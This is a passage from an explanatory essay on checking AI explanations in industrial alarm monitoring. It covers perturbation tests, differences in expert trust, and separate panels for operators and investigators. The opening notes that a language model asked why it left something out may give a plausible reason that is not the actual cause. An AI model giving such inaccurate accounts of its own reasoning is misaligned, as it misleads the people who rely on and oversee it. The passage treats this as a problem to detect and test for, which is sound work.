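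A language model's account of its own reasons is generated text, not a record of its calculation. If a manager asks the office assistant why it left out the qualification, it will probably give a sensible reason, whether or not that was the actual cause. The same can happen when a language model explains a different system. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes fluent but wrong accounts of an AI agent's behaviour. The researchers did not test whether these accounts would fool an operator, but suggest that a study with as few as ten participants could show whether they would.

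Experience may not protect people from a bad explanation. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which experts trusted explanations that matched what they already knew, while lay people paid more attention to whether the explanation matched the model. An engineer who expects bearing wear may therefore accept "vibration" as the reason even if the network's output depended on the load.

A plant with a test copy of the monitor can check an explanation by changing the input it names:

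1. Replay the readings from a past alarm and confirm that the score is still 82.
2. Replace the input named as most important with values from a healthy period, leave everything else alone, and note the new score.
3. Do the same with a few inputs that the explanation did not mention, including the maintenance tag.
4. Repeat this for about 20 alarms.

In the example, changing the vibration from 9 to 3 should lower the score from 82 to 52. If the score falls only to 79, the explanation is probably wrong about that alarm. If changing an input the explanation doesn't mention moves the score by 40 points, the explanation has left out something important.

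Nguyen and colleagues used a more thorough version of this test. They replaced between one and five of the top-ranked inputs with values drawn from the training data and calculated:

drop = original probability − average probability after the replacements

A larger drop means the explanation has identified inputs the model depends on. The result can still mislead if two sensors measure nearly the same thing, because the model may use the second when the first changes, so the engineer should then change both together. A plant without a test copy could ask the vendor to run the test on alarms the plant chooses.

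The test is slightly different for the office assistant. If it gives an expired certificate as its reason for leaving out a qualification, the manager can change the expiry date in a copy of the file and request the summary again. The manager should request the summary about ten times for each version of the file, because the answers vary by chance.

An explanation that passes the test describes the model correctly, but the model can still be wrong. Jabbour's heatmaps could have passed, because the biased models did use signs of age.

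### Seconds at the screen, days afterwards

The shift engineer may have less than a minute to decide whether the alarm is urgent, whether a sensor might be faulty and what to check first. An explanation that shows the top inputs, any warnings and the next step is enough for that. Ramachandram and colleagues give the example of a radiologist treating a stroke patient, where a complete explanation could cause a dangerous delay. They expect organisations to choose a faster, narrower explanation in such cases.

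An engineer investigating a missed failure has days to work and needs much more information than someone responding to an alarm. They might compare attributions against several baselines, replay the readings with one sensor changed at a time, and look for similar cases in the log. Information that distracts someone during an alarm can be valuable to the engineer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the apartments their formula would get wrong by looking at its coefficients, the same numbers that seem to have distracted their participants.

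A plant could therefore ask the vendor for a short panel for the control room and a separate file with the full details for investigators. Before adopting the panel, it could replay past cases to its own staff, show the explanations to only one of two groups, and count how many decisions each group gets right. The cases must include false alarms and failures that the monitor missed, because if the monitor were always right, an explanation that merely made people follow it more often would look like an improvement.
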